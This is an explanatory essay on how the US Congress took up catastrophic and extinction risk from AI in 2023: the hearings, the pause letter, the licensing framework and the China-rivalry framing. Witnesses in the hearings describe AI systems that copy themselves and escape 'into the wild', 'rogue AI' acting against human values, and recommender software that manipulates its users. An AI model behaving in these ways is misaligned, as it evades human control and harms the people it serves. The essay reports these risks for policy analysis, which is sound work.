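# The 2023 congressional opening to catastrophic AI risk and why it faded

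## Congress, AI and competition with China before 2023

In 2023 the United States Senate discussed, in public hearings and in closed meetings with outside experts, whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause mass death or human extinction. Two senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to develop the most capable models. But when four senators from both parties published the Senate's main document on AI in May 2024, they put research spending and competition with China first. No law on catastrophic risk followed, though Congress was considering the subject again by 2026.

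Catastrophic AI risk here means the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or worse. The harm could come from misuse, such as using a model to help build a biological weapon. It could also come from loss of control, where AI systems, whoever built them, act against human intentions in ways people can no longer correct. Extinction risk is the part of this risk in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

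By the end of 2022, Congress had created a national commission on AI and passed a very large law on computer chips, and the Commerce Department had cut China off from the best chips. Nearly all of this activity treated AI as a contest between countries. The one small exception was a law on global catastrophes that hardly anyone outside the field noticed.

### How an idea becomes federal law

Senators can spend a great deal of time on a subject without changing the law, so the scale below tracks legislative progress. It follows the stages described in *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, the Congressional Research Service, with two additions. The first is a published framework, included because the best-known proposal of 2023 took that form. The second is appropriation, in the last row, which the Research Service covers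 in separate reports. It is included because a law can pass without any money behind it.

| Stage | What happens | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | A committee questions invited witnesses, normally in public | Nothing binding |
| Legislative framework | Members publish an outline of what a bill should contain | Nothing binding; it has no legal force and no bill number |
| Bill | A member introduces legal text, which gets a number and goes to a committee | Nothing yet, and the text lapses when the two-year Congress ends |
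| Committee vote | The committee amends the text in a "markup" and votes on sending it to the full chamber | The committee's recommendation |
| Floor vote | The House or the Senate votes on the bill | That chamber's consent |
| Enactment | Both chambers pass identical text and the President signs it, or two-thirds of each chamber override a veto | The law |
| Appropriation | Congress passes a law that releases money | The funding |

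Many bills skip or reorder the usual steps, according to the Congressional Research Service, and a bill can advance without any hearing. Most bills stop early because each committee receives far more than it can examine and its chair decides which ones get attention. A Senate bill normally goes only to the committee with jurisdiction over its main subject. On most questions, ending debate on the Senate floor takes three-fifths of the chamber, usually 60 senators, so a contested bill nearly always needs votes from both parties.

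Congress authorizes programs and funds them in separate steps. An authorization gives an agency the legal authority to do something and may name a sum for it, but by itself it provides no funding (Saturno 2023, *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*). The agency can spend only after Congress passes an appropriation, and Congress may appropriate less than it authorized, or nothing. Appropriations normally come once a year, but Congress can also pass supplemental appropriations, typically mid-year, for urgent and unanticipated needs such as natural disasters (Congressional Research Service, *The Appropriations Process*).

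A small bill that would never get floor time of its own can become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy and which Congress passes every year. The fiscal year 2023 version was the 62nd in a row, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Summary of the Fiscal Year 2023 National Defense Authorization Act*. Because members regard the NDAA as a bill that must pass, they often attach other measures to it, including measures for agencies unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *FY23 NDAA*, a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics.

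Congress institutionalizes a concern when it turns attention into something lasting, such as a statute, an agency, a budget line or a binding duty. Hearings and frameworks do not qualify, because they do not require anyone to act differently afterward. A law requiring developers to test their models for catastrophic risk would qualify, as would a funded office to monitor that risk. A duty to write a report barely qualifies, because an agency can fulfill it without reducing the risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported in June 2025 that Congress had still enacted no broad regulatory authority over AI, only narrower provisions. Some of those provisions did create lasting institutions, but to support research and national competitiveness rather than to address catastrophic risk.

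### Shared threat and rivalry

People who want Congress to act on AI have tended to describe the problem in one of two ways. The shared-threat framing presents advanced AI as a danger to every country, which they should meet with restraint and cooperation. A senator using it might say, "A system that nobody can control would be as dangerous to Beijing as to Washington, so both should hold back." The rivalry framing presents advanced AI as a contest that the United States must win, above all against China. A senator using it might say, "If we slow down, China will get there first."

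One can fear an uncontrollable AI system and also fear that China will build it, and some witnesses have argued both in the same hearing. But the two framings, shared threat and rivalry, tend to lead to different laws. People who start from the shared threat ask for limits on what American companies may build, and perhaps for a treaty. Those who start from rivalry are more likely to ask for research money and limits on what American companies may sell abroad, and to see any limit at home as helping China.

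*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes how an issue comes to be treated as a matter of security. A speaker with some authority claims that something valued, such as a nation or a species, faces a threat to its existence, and asks for an exceptional measure that ordinary politics would not allow. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, the issue moves out of normal political bargaining, a process the book calls securitization. If the audience does not accept it, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move". The theory does not require the threat to be real, and Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to see issues handled by ordinary politics. Applied to AI in Congress, the theory distinguishes a witness warning of extinction at a hearing from the Senate acting as though it believes the warning.

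### The commission, the chip law and the export controls

The framing of AI as a rivalry with China had official backing well before 2023. In the NDAA for fiscal year 2019, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) and told it to recommend ways to advance AI to "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States", wording that the commission's *Final Report* repeats in its preface. A commission created to advance AI for national defence was unlikely to conclude that the country should hold the technology back.

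The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, delivered a report of some 750 pages in March 2021. In *Accelerating AI Innovation*, the summary chapter on research in the part titled "Winning the Technology Competition", the commission wrote that a lack of national urgency was dangerous in view of China's state-directed progress. It recommended that the government double its non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached 32 billion dollars in fiscal year 2026. The government had spent just under one billion dollars in fiscal year 2020. The commission chose the target because it would bring AI spending close to what Washington spends on biomedical research.

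Besides the 32 billion, AIP reported, the commission wanted the Defense Department's AI research budget to reach 8 billion dollars a year by 2025. *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), a more detailed blueprint from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, asked Congress to "authorize and appropriate" funds for a new National Technology Foundation. This agency would carry research towards practical use, on a budget rising to 20 billion dollars a year. A draft that Defense Daily saw before publication added about 30 billion dollars over five years for microelectronics. The commissioners also addressed danger, urging the United States to affirm that only human beings may authorize the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. But the report focused on money and speed. The senators who wrote the roadmap of May 2024 adopted the commission's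 spending target after the commission had ended.

Some members of Congress already held similar views. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had introduced a bill that would have given the National Science Foundation an additional $100 billion over five years, according to the Computing Research Association's account of the NSCAI report (CRA 2021). Schumer and his Republican partner on the bill, Todd Young of Indiana, were both in the four-member group that ran the Senate's AI forums in 2023.

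After two years of rewriting, much of their bill became part of the CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022. The Senate had passed it by 64 votes to 33, with 17 Republicans in favour. The Act appropriated about 52 billion dollars for semiconductors, most of it to subsidize factories in the United States, and barred companies that took the subsidies from substantially expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years. For science, it mostly authorized spending, setting much larger sums for the National Science Foundation and other agencies but leaving later Congresses to appropriate the money. They had not done so by May 2024, when a bipartisan group of senators called in their AI roadmap for full funding of the Act's outstanding accounts, according to CRA's *Bipartisan Group of Senators Release Legislative Roadmap Report on Artificial Intelligence Policy*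 (2024). So even the rivalry framing, which both parties supported, did not secure all the funding the Act had authorized.

The executive branch went further than Congress. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued rules that required a licence to export the most advanced computing chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. The Bureau said it would presume against granting most such licences. The controls covered the Nvidia processors that AI companies then used to train their largest models. The Bureau cited China's use of such chips for advanced weapons, military decision-making and surveillance as its reasons. Congress did not vote on these rules, because the Bureau already had the power to issue them under a 2018 export-control statute, which had also passed as part of an NDAA.

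This is among the clearest cases of securitization in technology policy. Officials described a commercial product as a threat to national security and then cut off a profitable trade in it, with the approval of leading figures in both parties. A licensing regime for advanced AI therefore existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but it applied to chip exports to China. An American company could train a model of any size at home without permission. Whether the coalition behind the chip measures later absorbed the worry about AI risk is disputed.

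### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

The exception came from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which handles emergency management. In June 2022 its two leaders, the Republican Rob Portman and the Democrat Gary Peters, introduced a bill to make the government prepare for disasters that could set back or destroy civilization. COVID-19 was the obvious prompt, but the committee's press release, *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, also listed "AI systems gone awry" beside new diseases and supervolcanoes. In it, Portman spoke of "runaway uses" of AI. These phrases at least hint at loss of control. The committee's formal report on the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), was more cautious and mentioned only the chance that people might abuse AI.

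The committee approved the bill by voice vote on 3 August 2022, with Hawley among the ten senators present. A voice vote doesn't record how each senator voted, so it doesn't show his views at the time, but he had encountered the subject before the 2023 hearings. The bill became law on 23 December 2022 as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2023.

The law required very little on AI, and none of its requirements named it. The definitions and the reporting duty, as they stand in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, refer to "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". That phrase easily covers AI, and "accidental" leaves room for loss of control as well as misuse. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must send Congress an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk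 within a year and then every ten years. It must include expert estimates of the risk over the next 30 years, a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall in the next ten, and, where appropriate, recommendations for legislation. Another section requires a strategy for meeting the population's basic needs, such as food and shelter, after a catastrophe.

The law created a binding duty, which a hearing or a framework cannot do, but the duty fell on government officials. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee had noted that its version placed no mandates on private companies, and the reporting duty in the final text places none on AI developers. The committee's bill would also have had the President set up a permanent interagency committee on catastrophic risk, whereas the enacted law gives the assessment to two existing officials, who must consult the rest of the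 government. The law requires a report only every ten years, which is infrequent for a technology that changes from month to month.

The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA interpreted the law as covering AI. They asked a research centre that the RAND Corporation runs for the department to assess six hazards, including AI. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), appeared after the deadline for the department's first report to Congress had passed. It was probably the most direct treatment of catastrophic AI risk that any act of Congress had yet produced, but it contained no numbers on AI. The researchers estimated that asteroids wide enough to cause global devastation strike about once every ten million years, and that the largest volcanic eruptions occur about once every 15,000 years. They called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe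 "deeply uncertain" because there was little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling to go on.

Willis and colleagues still listed a pause in AI development until safety protocols exist among the possible ways to lower the risk. They also urged wider international dialogue on all six hazards, so the shared-threat framing appeared in a document that the US government had paid for. But they advised governments to draw up plans and strategies where the evidence about a hazard is adequate, and to fund research where the uncertainty is large. By their account of the evidence, most of the work on AI still belonged under research.

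## The Senate Judiciary hearings of May and July 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By the following May, a panic about cheating on homework had grown into wider worries about falsehoods, copyright and jobs, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*. PBS did not list human extinction among those worries, and it saw no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules. Scientists and company heads brought the worry about extinction to the Senate, and some of them signed two short public documents that spring. A Judiciary subcommittee called six witnesses in May and July, five of whom signed at least one of the documents.

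### The pause letter and the extinction statement

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its newest model, eight days earlier. The signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to stop, and they cited the danger of losing control of civilization among their reasons. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In mid-May Marcus told senators that about 27,000 people had signed, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official transcript of the May hearing.

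The second document appeared on 30 May, six months after ChatGPT's release. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Russell signed again. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google to speak freely about the danger, signed too. So did the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. One member of the House also signed, the California Democrat Ted Lieu.

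None of those three company heads had signed the March letter, which would have stopped their most important work, while the May sentence committed them to nothing. In Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's terms, the March signers made a full securitizing move, whereas the May signers named the threat but asked for no exceptional measure. That probably made their sentence easier to sign and to repeat at a hearing, but it gave senators no guidance on what to do.

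### Altman's worst fear

The Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held its first AI hearing on 16 May. Blumenthal chaired it, and Hawley was the senior Republican. The witnesses were Altman, Marcus, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Thirteen senators attended, including several who did not sit on the subcommittee.

Blumenthal began by playing a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken in a clone of his voice, which software had made from his floor speeches. Like impersonation, the harms he then listed were everyday ones: disinformation, housing discrimination and fraud. He said that perhaps his biggest nightmare was the loss of huge numbers of jobs.

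When the questions began, Blumenthal quoted a 2015 blog post in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asked him what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs and did not mention the threat to humanity's existence. He called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature", and said he expected it to automate some jobs entirely and better ones to follow.

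When his turn came, Marcus said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the subcommittee what that fear was. Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said, without giving specifics, that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", that this could happen in many ways, and that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

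Blumenthal's question may have come from a misunderstanding, but he had met Altman privately before the hearing, and near its end he said that the danger from more capable systems might be closer than many people appreciated. He may instead have been steering towards a subject on which he knew how to legislate. Altman's reticence is harder to explain, because two weeks later he signed a statement about extinction, a word nobody had used at the May hearing.

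Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, came closest. He asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress do not understand AI, that they might rush to regulate it anyway and do damage, and that "a berserk wing of the artificial intelligence community" could, on purpose or by accident, use AI "to kill all of us". Then he asked each witness for two or three specific reforms.

Montgomery asked for disclosure of training data and model performance, and for rules on the highest-risk uses. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. He also wanted an agency that could recall products, and funding for research on safer AI. Only Altman tied his answer to Kennedy's third assumption. He proposed that before release, models should have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to copy themselves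 and escape "into the wild". This was the most concrete reference to loss of control that day. Kennedy asked Altman to send him the details, then asked whether he would like to run the agency and how much money he made.

### A licence, rules for uses, or lawsuits

Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. The agency would set safety standards built around tests for dangerous capabilities, and independent auditors would check whether a model met them.

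Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which models would need a licence. Altman replied that the easiest rule would be a threshold of computing power, which regulators would have to adjust as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which is harder to write but more accurate. Pressed for examples, he named a model that could manipulate people's beliefs and one that could help create new biological agents. Smaller companies, open-source developers and researchers would stay outside the licensing system. Altman also told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he wanted licences for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), not because of what models could do in 2023. AGI means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

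Altman's proposal therefore addressed catastrophic risk even though he hardly described the risk. Lindsey Graham, the South Carolina Republican, quickly supported it, comparing it to the licence needed to build a nuclear power plant. But a company might also favour regulation out of self-interest. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which rules burden small firms so heavily that only the big ones can comply. Altman answered that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. An agency might not keep to that under lobbying, and Hawley plainly doubted that it would.

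Montgomery argued that Congress should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Under what IBM called "precision regulation", the strictest rules would apply to the uses that could do people the most harm. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system and assess the effects of high-risk uses, including bias, beforehand. Existing regulators could enforce these rules in their own fields, so the country would not have to wait for a new agency. When Graham asked whether there should be one, she said, "I don't think so." She allowed that some tools might need licences.

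IBM's approach fits AI that screens job applicants or loan requests, where the use is known in advance and a regulator already exists. It fits general-purpose models much less well. Hirono pointed out that the same tool can write a joke or help commit election fraud, and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, objected that nobody yet knew all the high-risk uses. The approach is even harder to apply to catastrophic risk, because a model that can copy itself onto other machines or help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous before anybody has declared a use for it. Montgomery conceded to Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, that the existing regulators lacked resources and legal powers. Later, under friendly questioning from Booker, she agreed that one could imagine the need for a specialized agency.

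Hawley proposed a third idea, which was for Congress to create a federal right to sue for anyone harmed by an AI system. He said agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they supervise, so "why don't we just let people sue you?" Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley answered that the threat of a suit is what changes a company's behaviour, which is true for many products. Lawsuits are a weaker check on catastrophes, because the worst ones could leave no working courts, and the damages from others could still exceed what a company is able to pay.

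All three proposals left companies free to keep training larger models. Hawley asked about the pause letter, which was less than eight weeks old, but nobody at the hearing defended its call for a pause. Marcus said he had signed it "spiritually, not literally" and now favoured holding back only very large public releases until developers could show they were safe. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to in the next six months, but that safety tests made more sense than "a calendar-clock pause". Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Booker said that nobody was pausing, and Blumenthal warned that "the world won't wait" and that adversaries were moving ahead.

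### Three accounts of catastrophe

The subcommittee held another AI hearing on 25 July, the Judiciary Committee's fifth of the year according to *The Future is Here* (2023), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The witnesses were Amodei, Bengio and Russell, who had all signed the extinction statement. Only five senators attended, so far fewer heard these detailed warnings than had heard Altman. The low turnout may mean little, since many senators were flying back to Washington that day, according to Blumenthal.

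*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (Amodei, 2023) describes Anthropic as a company that aims to lead by example in making AI safer and more controllable. Amodei told the subcommittee that AI already posed problems of bias, privacy and misinformation. He expected misuse to come next, as AI improved at science and engineering, followed by the question of whether fully autonomous systems might threaten humanity. He focused on misuse, particularly in biology.

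Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in a textbook, and that the scarcity of this expertise protects the public. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity specialists testing whether AI could supply it, and found that the models of 2023 could fill in some of the missing steps, "incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued along the same line, he saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all of them within two to three years, between mid-2025 and mid-2026, enabling many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. He said the officials Anthropic had briefed found the results disquieting.

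Amodei's warning was the most precise at either hearing, but senators had no way to check it. According to the transcript of the July session, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he gave no figures for how often the models had succeeded. His forecast also assumed that models would master the hard steps about as fast as they had mastered the easier ones. It concerned only knowledge, and an attacker would still need materials, equipment and some laboratory skill.

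Amodei wanted the government to secure the supply chain for AI chips and protect AI models from theft. He also wanted every powerful new model to pass safety tests before release, including tests run by outside experts and by national security specialists in government. Because the science of testing was at an early stage, he asked for money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, and for shared computing for researchers. He did not mind whether a new or existing agency did the work, provided it happened fast.

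Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, was more worried about loss of control. He said severe harm could come from people using an AI system for harmful ends, or from a system that develops strategies at odds with human values without anyone intending it. The amount of harm would depend on who had access to the system, how closely its aims matched its makers' intentions, how capable it was, and how far it could act on the world. Researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but he now thought it could come within a few years or a few decades. The possibility that it would arrive within five years troubled him because the defences would take longer than that to build.

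He asked for licences with fixed duties to assess and limit harm, and for spending on safety to match what the world spends on making AI more capable. He calculated that regulation done well might cut the probability of a "rogue AI" by a factor of about 100, but did not tell the subcommittee how he had reached that number. Since no rule would stop everyone, he also wanted several secure laboratories, in different allied countries, to develop countermeasures against an AI system that had escaped control. If one of those countries ceased to be a democracy, the others could still respond.

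Russell, a professor at Berkeley, asked, "How do we maintain power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves?" Much of his research concerned what he called the King Midas problem, in which a machine pursues exactly the goal its designers set and the goal turns out to be wrong. His example was social media software that designers had trained to maximize clicks, which it did by manipulating its users. He said the models behind chatbots posed a deeper problem because nobody knows what goals they have. They learn by imitating people and probably pick up human goals as a result.

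Russell gave no date for AGI, but he said many researchers saw it on the horizon, and he regarded the models of 2023 as one part of what it would require. He proposed a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people and a mandatory "kill switch" for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves. Companies would have to withdraw any system that broke such rules until they could show that it would never do so again. This was meant to make them spend their own money on understanding their products. Russell thought that was the best hope because, by the figures he had seen, AGI start-ups were receiving about $10 billion a month, far more than any government agency could match.

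The other witnesses' testimony showed that nobody can recall copies of a model that are already on other people's computers. Amodei explained that a company running a model on its own machines can monitor how people use it, change it, or cut off a user's access. The company can do none of those things once it has published the model for anyone to download, as Meta had done with its LLaMA models. Amodei thought the open models released so far carried limited risk but called the direction "very dangerous". Bengio wanted companies to stop publishing large trained models for anyone to download.

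The three men disagreed about which danger would come first and how soon, and Blumenthal understated some of this disagreement. He told them he thought they all agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Amodei had given two to three years only for the biological danger, and now said that truly autonomous models would take longer, though perhaps not much longer. Bengio replied that superhuman AI could also be a couple of decades away.

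### What the senators took up

Blumenthal's position had changed since May. He opened the July hearing by speaking of AI out of control, viruses that could start a pandemic, and "human extinction", and said many experts besides the three witnesses had raised the threat. He was probably referring to the statement published eight weeks earlier. He imagined an AI system deciding on its own to poison Washington's water supply, asked whether humans could develop countermeasures, and pressed for "safety brakes" that could shut a system down. He now wanted a regulatory agency and licensing for high-risk AI development.

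Senator Richard Blumenthal was the only person at the hearing who said "extinction", and the second time he said it, he added that the dangers also included job losses. His first question to the witnesses was about the 2024 election. His office's press release, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also began with election security.

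Hawley listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security. His nightmare was a world in which two or three corporations controlled AI and became governments unto themselves. He questioned Amodei about Google's reported $300 million investment in Anthropic, and about contractors in Kenya who had earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour screening violent and sexual text for ChatGPT. In May, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) had put election integrity and company liability in its headline. In July, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) led with Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and offshored jobs.

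Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked about fake videos of candidates and about scammers who imitate a granddaughter's voice. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked about privacy and about musicians whose work AI companies might copy. The transcript lists Ossoff as present but records no question from him. The problems Klobuchar and Blackburn raised had identifiable victims, many of them constituents, while nobody could yet point to anyone harmed by a loss of control over AI.

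People who already took the risk of extinction seriously came away pleased. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was meant to collect a handful of quotations about existential risk, but it reports that the hearing contained surprisingly many. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) praised the witnesses and senators for a substantive discussion of the subject. Both reactions were justified by the standard of earlier hearings, though most of the discussion came from the witnesses and one senator.

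Regret about social media motivated the other senators. In May, at least six of the thirteen said that Congress had failed to regulate it in time or that the country must not repeat the experience, and in July all four senators who spoke drew on the same history. In 1996 Congress had passed Section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said it was meant to give a new industry breathing space to see what happened. He said the result was child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales, and that he didn't "want to repeat that mistake again."

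The memory of social media helped the people warning about extinction by giving both parties a reason to act on AI before harm had occurred, as a warning about an unprecedented catastrophe requires. But it also drew attention to other harms, chiefly to children, elections and privacy, and to the remedy of making companies liable in court. After the May hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. They did not propose licensing until they published a framework in September.

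Several senators also compared AI to nuclear technology, which led more naturally to licensing. Hawley wondered in May whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, said, like Graham, that nobody builds a reactor without a licence. Blumenthal told the July witnesses that he had been reading a biography of Robert Oppenheimer. But the senators had no personal history with nuclear regulation, whereas several had spent years on social media bills that never reached a Senate floor vote. That experience made them both eager and doubtful. Hawley complained in July of "absolutely zero movement" on Big Tech from the leaders of both parties. Klobuchar warned that if Congress did not act soon, the bipartisan mood could decay into "not just partisanship but inaction".

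### China in the two hearings

China came up in five passages in May and four in July, and speakers gave it quite different roles.

| Hearing | Speaker | Role given to China |
|---|---|---|
| May | Hawley | An adversary also developing AI |
| May | Graham | The country without which no global standard would work |
| May | Coons | A government insisting that AI reinforce Communist Party values |
| May | Altman | A rival that could pull ahead if rules slowed American companies |
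| May | Blumenthal | A source of national security threats, left for another day |
| July | Blumenthal | A country that apparently agreed AI should not govern the use of nuclear weapons |
| July | Hawley | A supplier to cut off, and a possible invader of Taiwan, where much of the world's chip production takes place |
| July | Russell | A competitor whose threat people had slightly overstated |
| July | Bengio | The first country with which to agree safety rules |

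Only Altman presented competition with China as a risk of regulation, though he supported regulation himself. When Welch asked what dangers a new agency might bring, Altman first named the danger of slowing American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". No senator at either hearing argued that the United States should reject licensing because of China.

Russell, who had visited China's main AGI institutions the month before, gave the only detailed assessment. He said Chinese laboratories had mostly built copies of American systems that were not nearly as good as the originals. Their real strength, he said, was surveillance, and about 40 of the 50 leading AI start-ups honoured at an event he attended in Tianjin had state security as their main customer. His assessment of China's position in the summer of 2023 would have supported an argument that the United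 States had time to be careful, but no senator used it that way. Hawley had already called for "strategic decoupling" from China at every point in the supply chain.

Blumenthal rejected the pause in May partly because adversaries were moving ahead. But rivalry was also used to argue for safety rules. Amodei, who spoke of adversaries without naming China, argued that controls on the supply chain would give the United States "enough breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies without giving up its lead. His argument combined the framings of shared threat and rivalry, and gave senators who cared mainly about the contest a reason to accept safety rules. It also made those rules look practical only as long as the United States stayed ahead.

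## The Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework of September 2023

Six weeks after the July hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page legislative framework for AI. Its first proposal was to require companies developing the most capable general-purpose models to get a licence from a new, independent regulator.

The senators announced the framework on Friday 8 September 2023 (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023). AGORA's archive entry, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), gives the date as 7 September. Both senators described their plan to the New York Times that Thursday, but Kang (2023) reported in *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework for A.I. Laws* that the announcement was still to come. The August date that also circulates is wrong, since Senator Blumenthal's office lists the announcement among the events of 1 to 8 September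 in *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023).

### The five pillars

The text that Senator Blumenthal's office published has five parts, which the table gives in the senators' order.

| Pillar | What the senators wanted | Harms the text names |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing by an independent oversight body | Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, or of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, register and meet licence conditions; the body can audit them | None directly, though the body would report on economic effects such as those on employment |
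| Legal accountability | The oversight body and private individuals can take companies to court; Section 230 does not protect AI | Breaches of privacy and civil rights, sexual deepfakes of real people, child sexual abuse material, election interference |
| National security and international competition | Export controls, sanctions and other limits on the transfer of advanced models and hardware | Transfers to China, Russia, other adversaries and gross violators of human rights |
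| Transparency | Developers disclose essential facts about their models and open them to independent researchers; a public database records serious failures | Deepfakes, and AI failures that cause harm |
| Consumers and children | People learn when AI makes a decision about them, can ask for human review and control their personal data; strict limits apply to generative AI involving children | Adverse automated decisions, misuse of personal data, harm to children |

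The framework combined two competing proposals from May, Altman's for a licensing agency and Hawley's for a right to sue. In June, Hawley had also circulated his own five principles, which focused on corporate guardrails, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023).

### One model, from registration to court

If Congress had passed the framework word for word, a company that had just trained a model about as capable as GPT-4 would have had to register, because the senators gave GPT-4 as their example of a sophisticated general-purpose model. But they set no threshold for computing power or capability, so a company with a slightly weaker model could not have told whether the rule applied to it. The text also leaves unclear when a company would have to register. If it could wait until just before release, the regulator would know nothing about a model still in training or one the company used only internally.

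To get its licence, the company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. Read literally, the framework requires a testing programme but doesn't define a failing result. If the company's tests found that its model could supply some of the missing steps for making a biological weapon, as Amodei had said Anthropic's tests found, the company could record the result and still qualify. A real statute would almost certainly have given the regulator grounds for refusal, but the senators had not chosen any. Those grounds would determine whether the licence could stop dangerous models or only required companies to file paperwork.

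The regulator could also audit companies "seeking licenses", though it is unclear whether it could audit them again once they had one. Altman had wanted a licence that the agency could revoke, but the framework does not mention revocation or any penalty for releasing a model without a licence. It proposes strong conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff and does not specify their number, their pay or who appoints them. Many of the people able to audit these models worked for the companies that built them, so strict rules would have made hiring harder.

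Once the model was on sale, the company would have to tell its users and business customers about the training data and the model's limits, accuracy and safety. It would also have to report serious failures. These duties are easiest to meet when a company runs the model on its own machines. A company that published the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) might never hear of a failure. The framework does not mention open weights, so it neither exempts nor forbids their release.

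Finally, a bank might use the model to screen loan applications and reject people because of their race. A rejected applicant would have the right to know that AI had made the decision, to ask a person to review it, and to sue. The text doesn't specify whether the bank or the developer would be liable, or whether the applicant would have to prove negligence, but courts are used to answering such questions. If the model instead helped someone start an epidemic, the survivors would formally have the same right to sue, but they would first have to trace the disease to somebody's conversation with a chatbot.

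### Ordinary harms and extinction

The framework therefore covers everyday harms much more fully than catastrophic ones. Blumenthal had warned of human extinction in July, but the framework does not mention extinction, mass death, biological weapons or loss of control. In July he had used "safety brakes" to mean a way to shut down a dangerous system, but in the framework the term covers notice of automated decisions and the right to human review. The omission may have been tactical. Hawley's declared priorities were workers, children, consumers and national security, and the text addresses all four.

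Licensing was still relevant to extinction risk because it was the only pillar that singled out models for their general capability and checked them before release. Depending on its concerns, a regulator could have demanded tests for biological knowledge or self-copying, or licensed the same model after checking it for bias. Nearly all the protection against catastrophe would have depended on details the senators had yet to write. According to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, the bill they introduced in September 2025 did require tests for weaponization and loss of control.

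The Commerce Department already had the powers and staff to carry out the national security pillar. It had been restricting exports of advanced chips to China for eleven months, and Blumenthal and Hawley wanted Congress to extend such controls to AI models and to more countries. The framework's limits on what companies could release at home required a new regulator, so Congress or the President could easily tighten export controls without limiting domestic releases.

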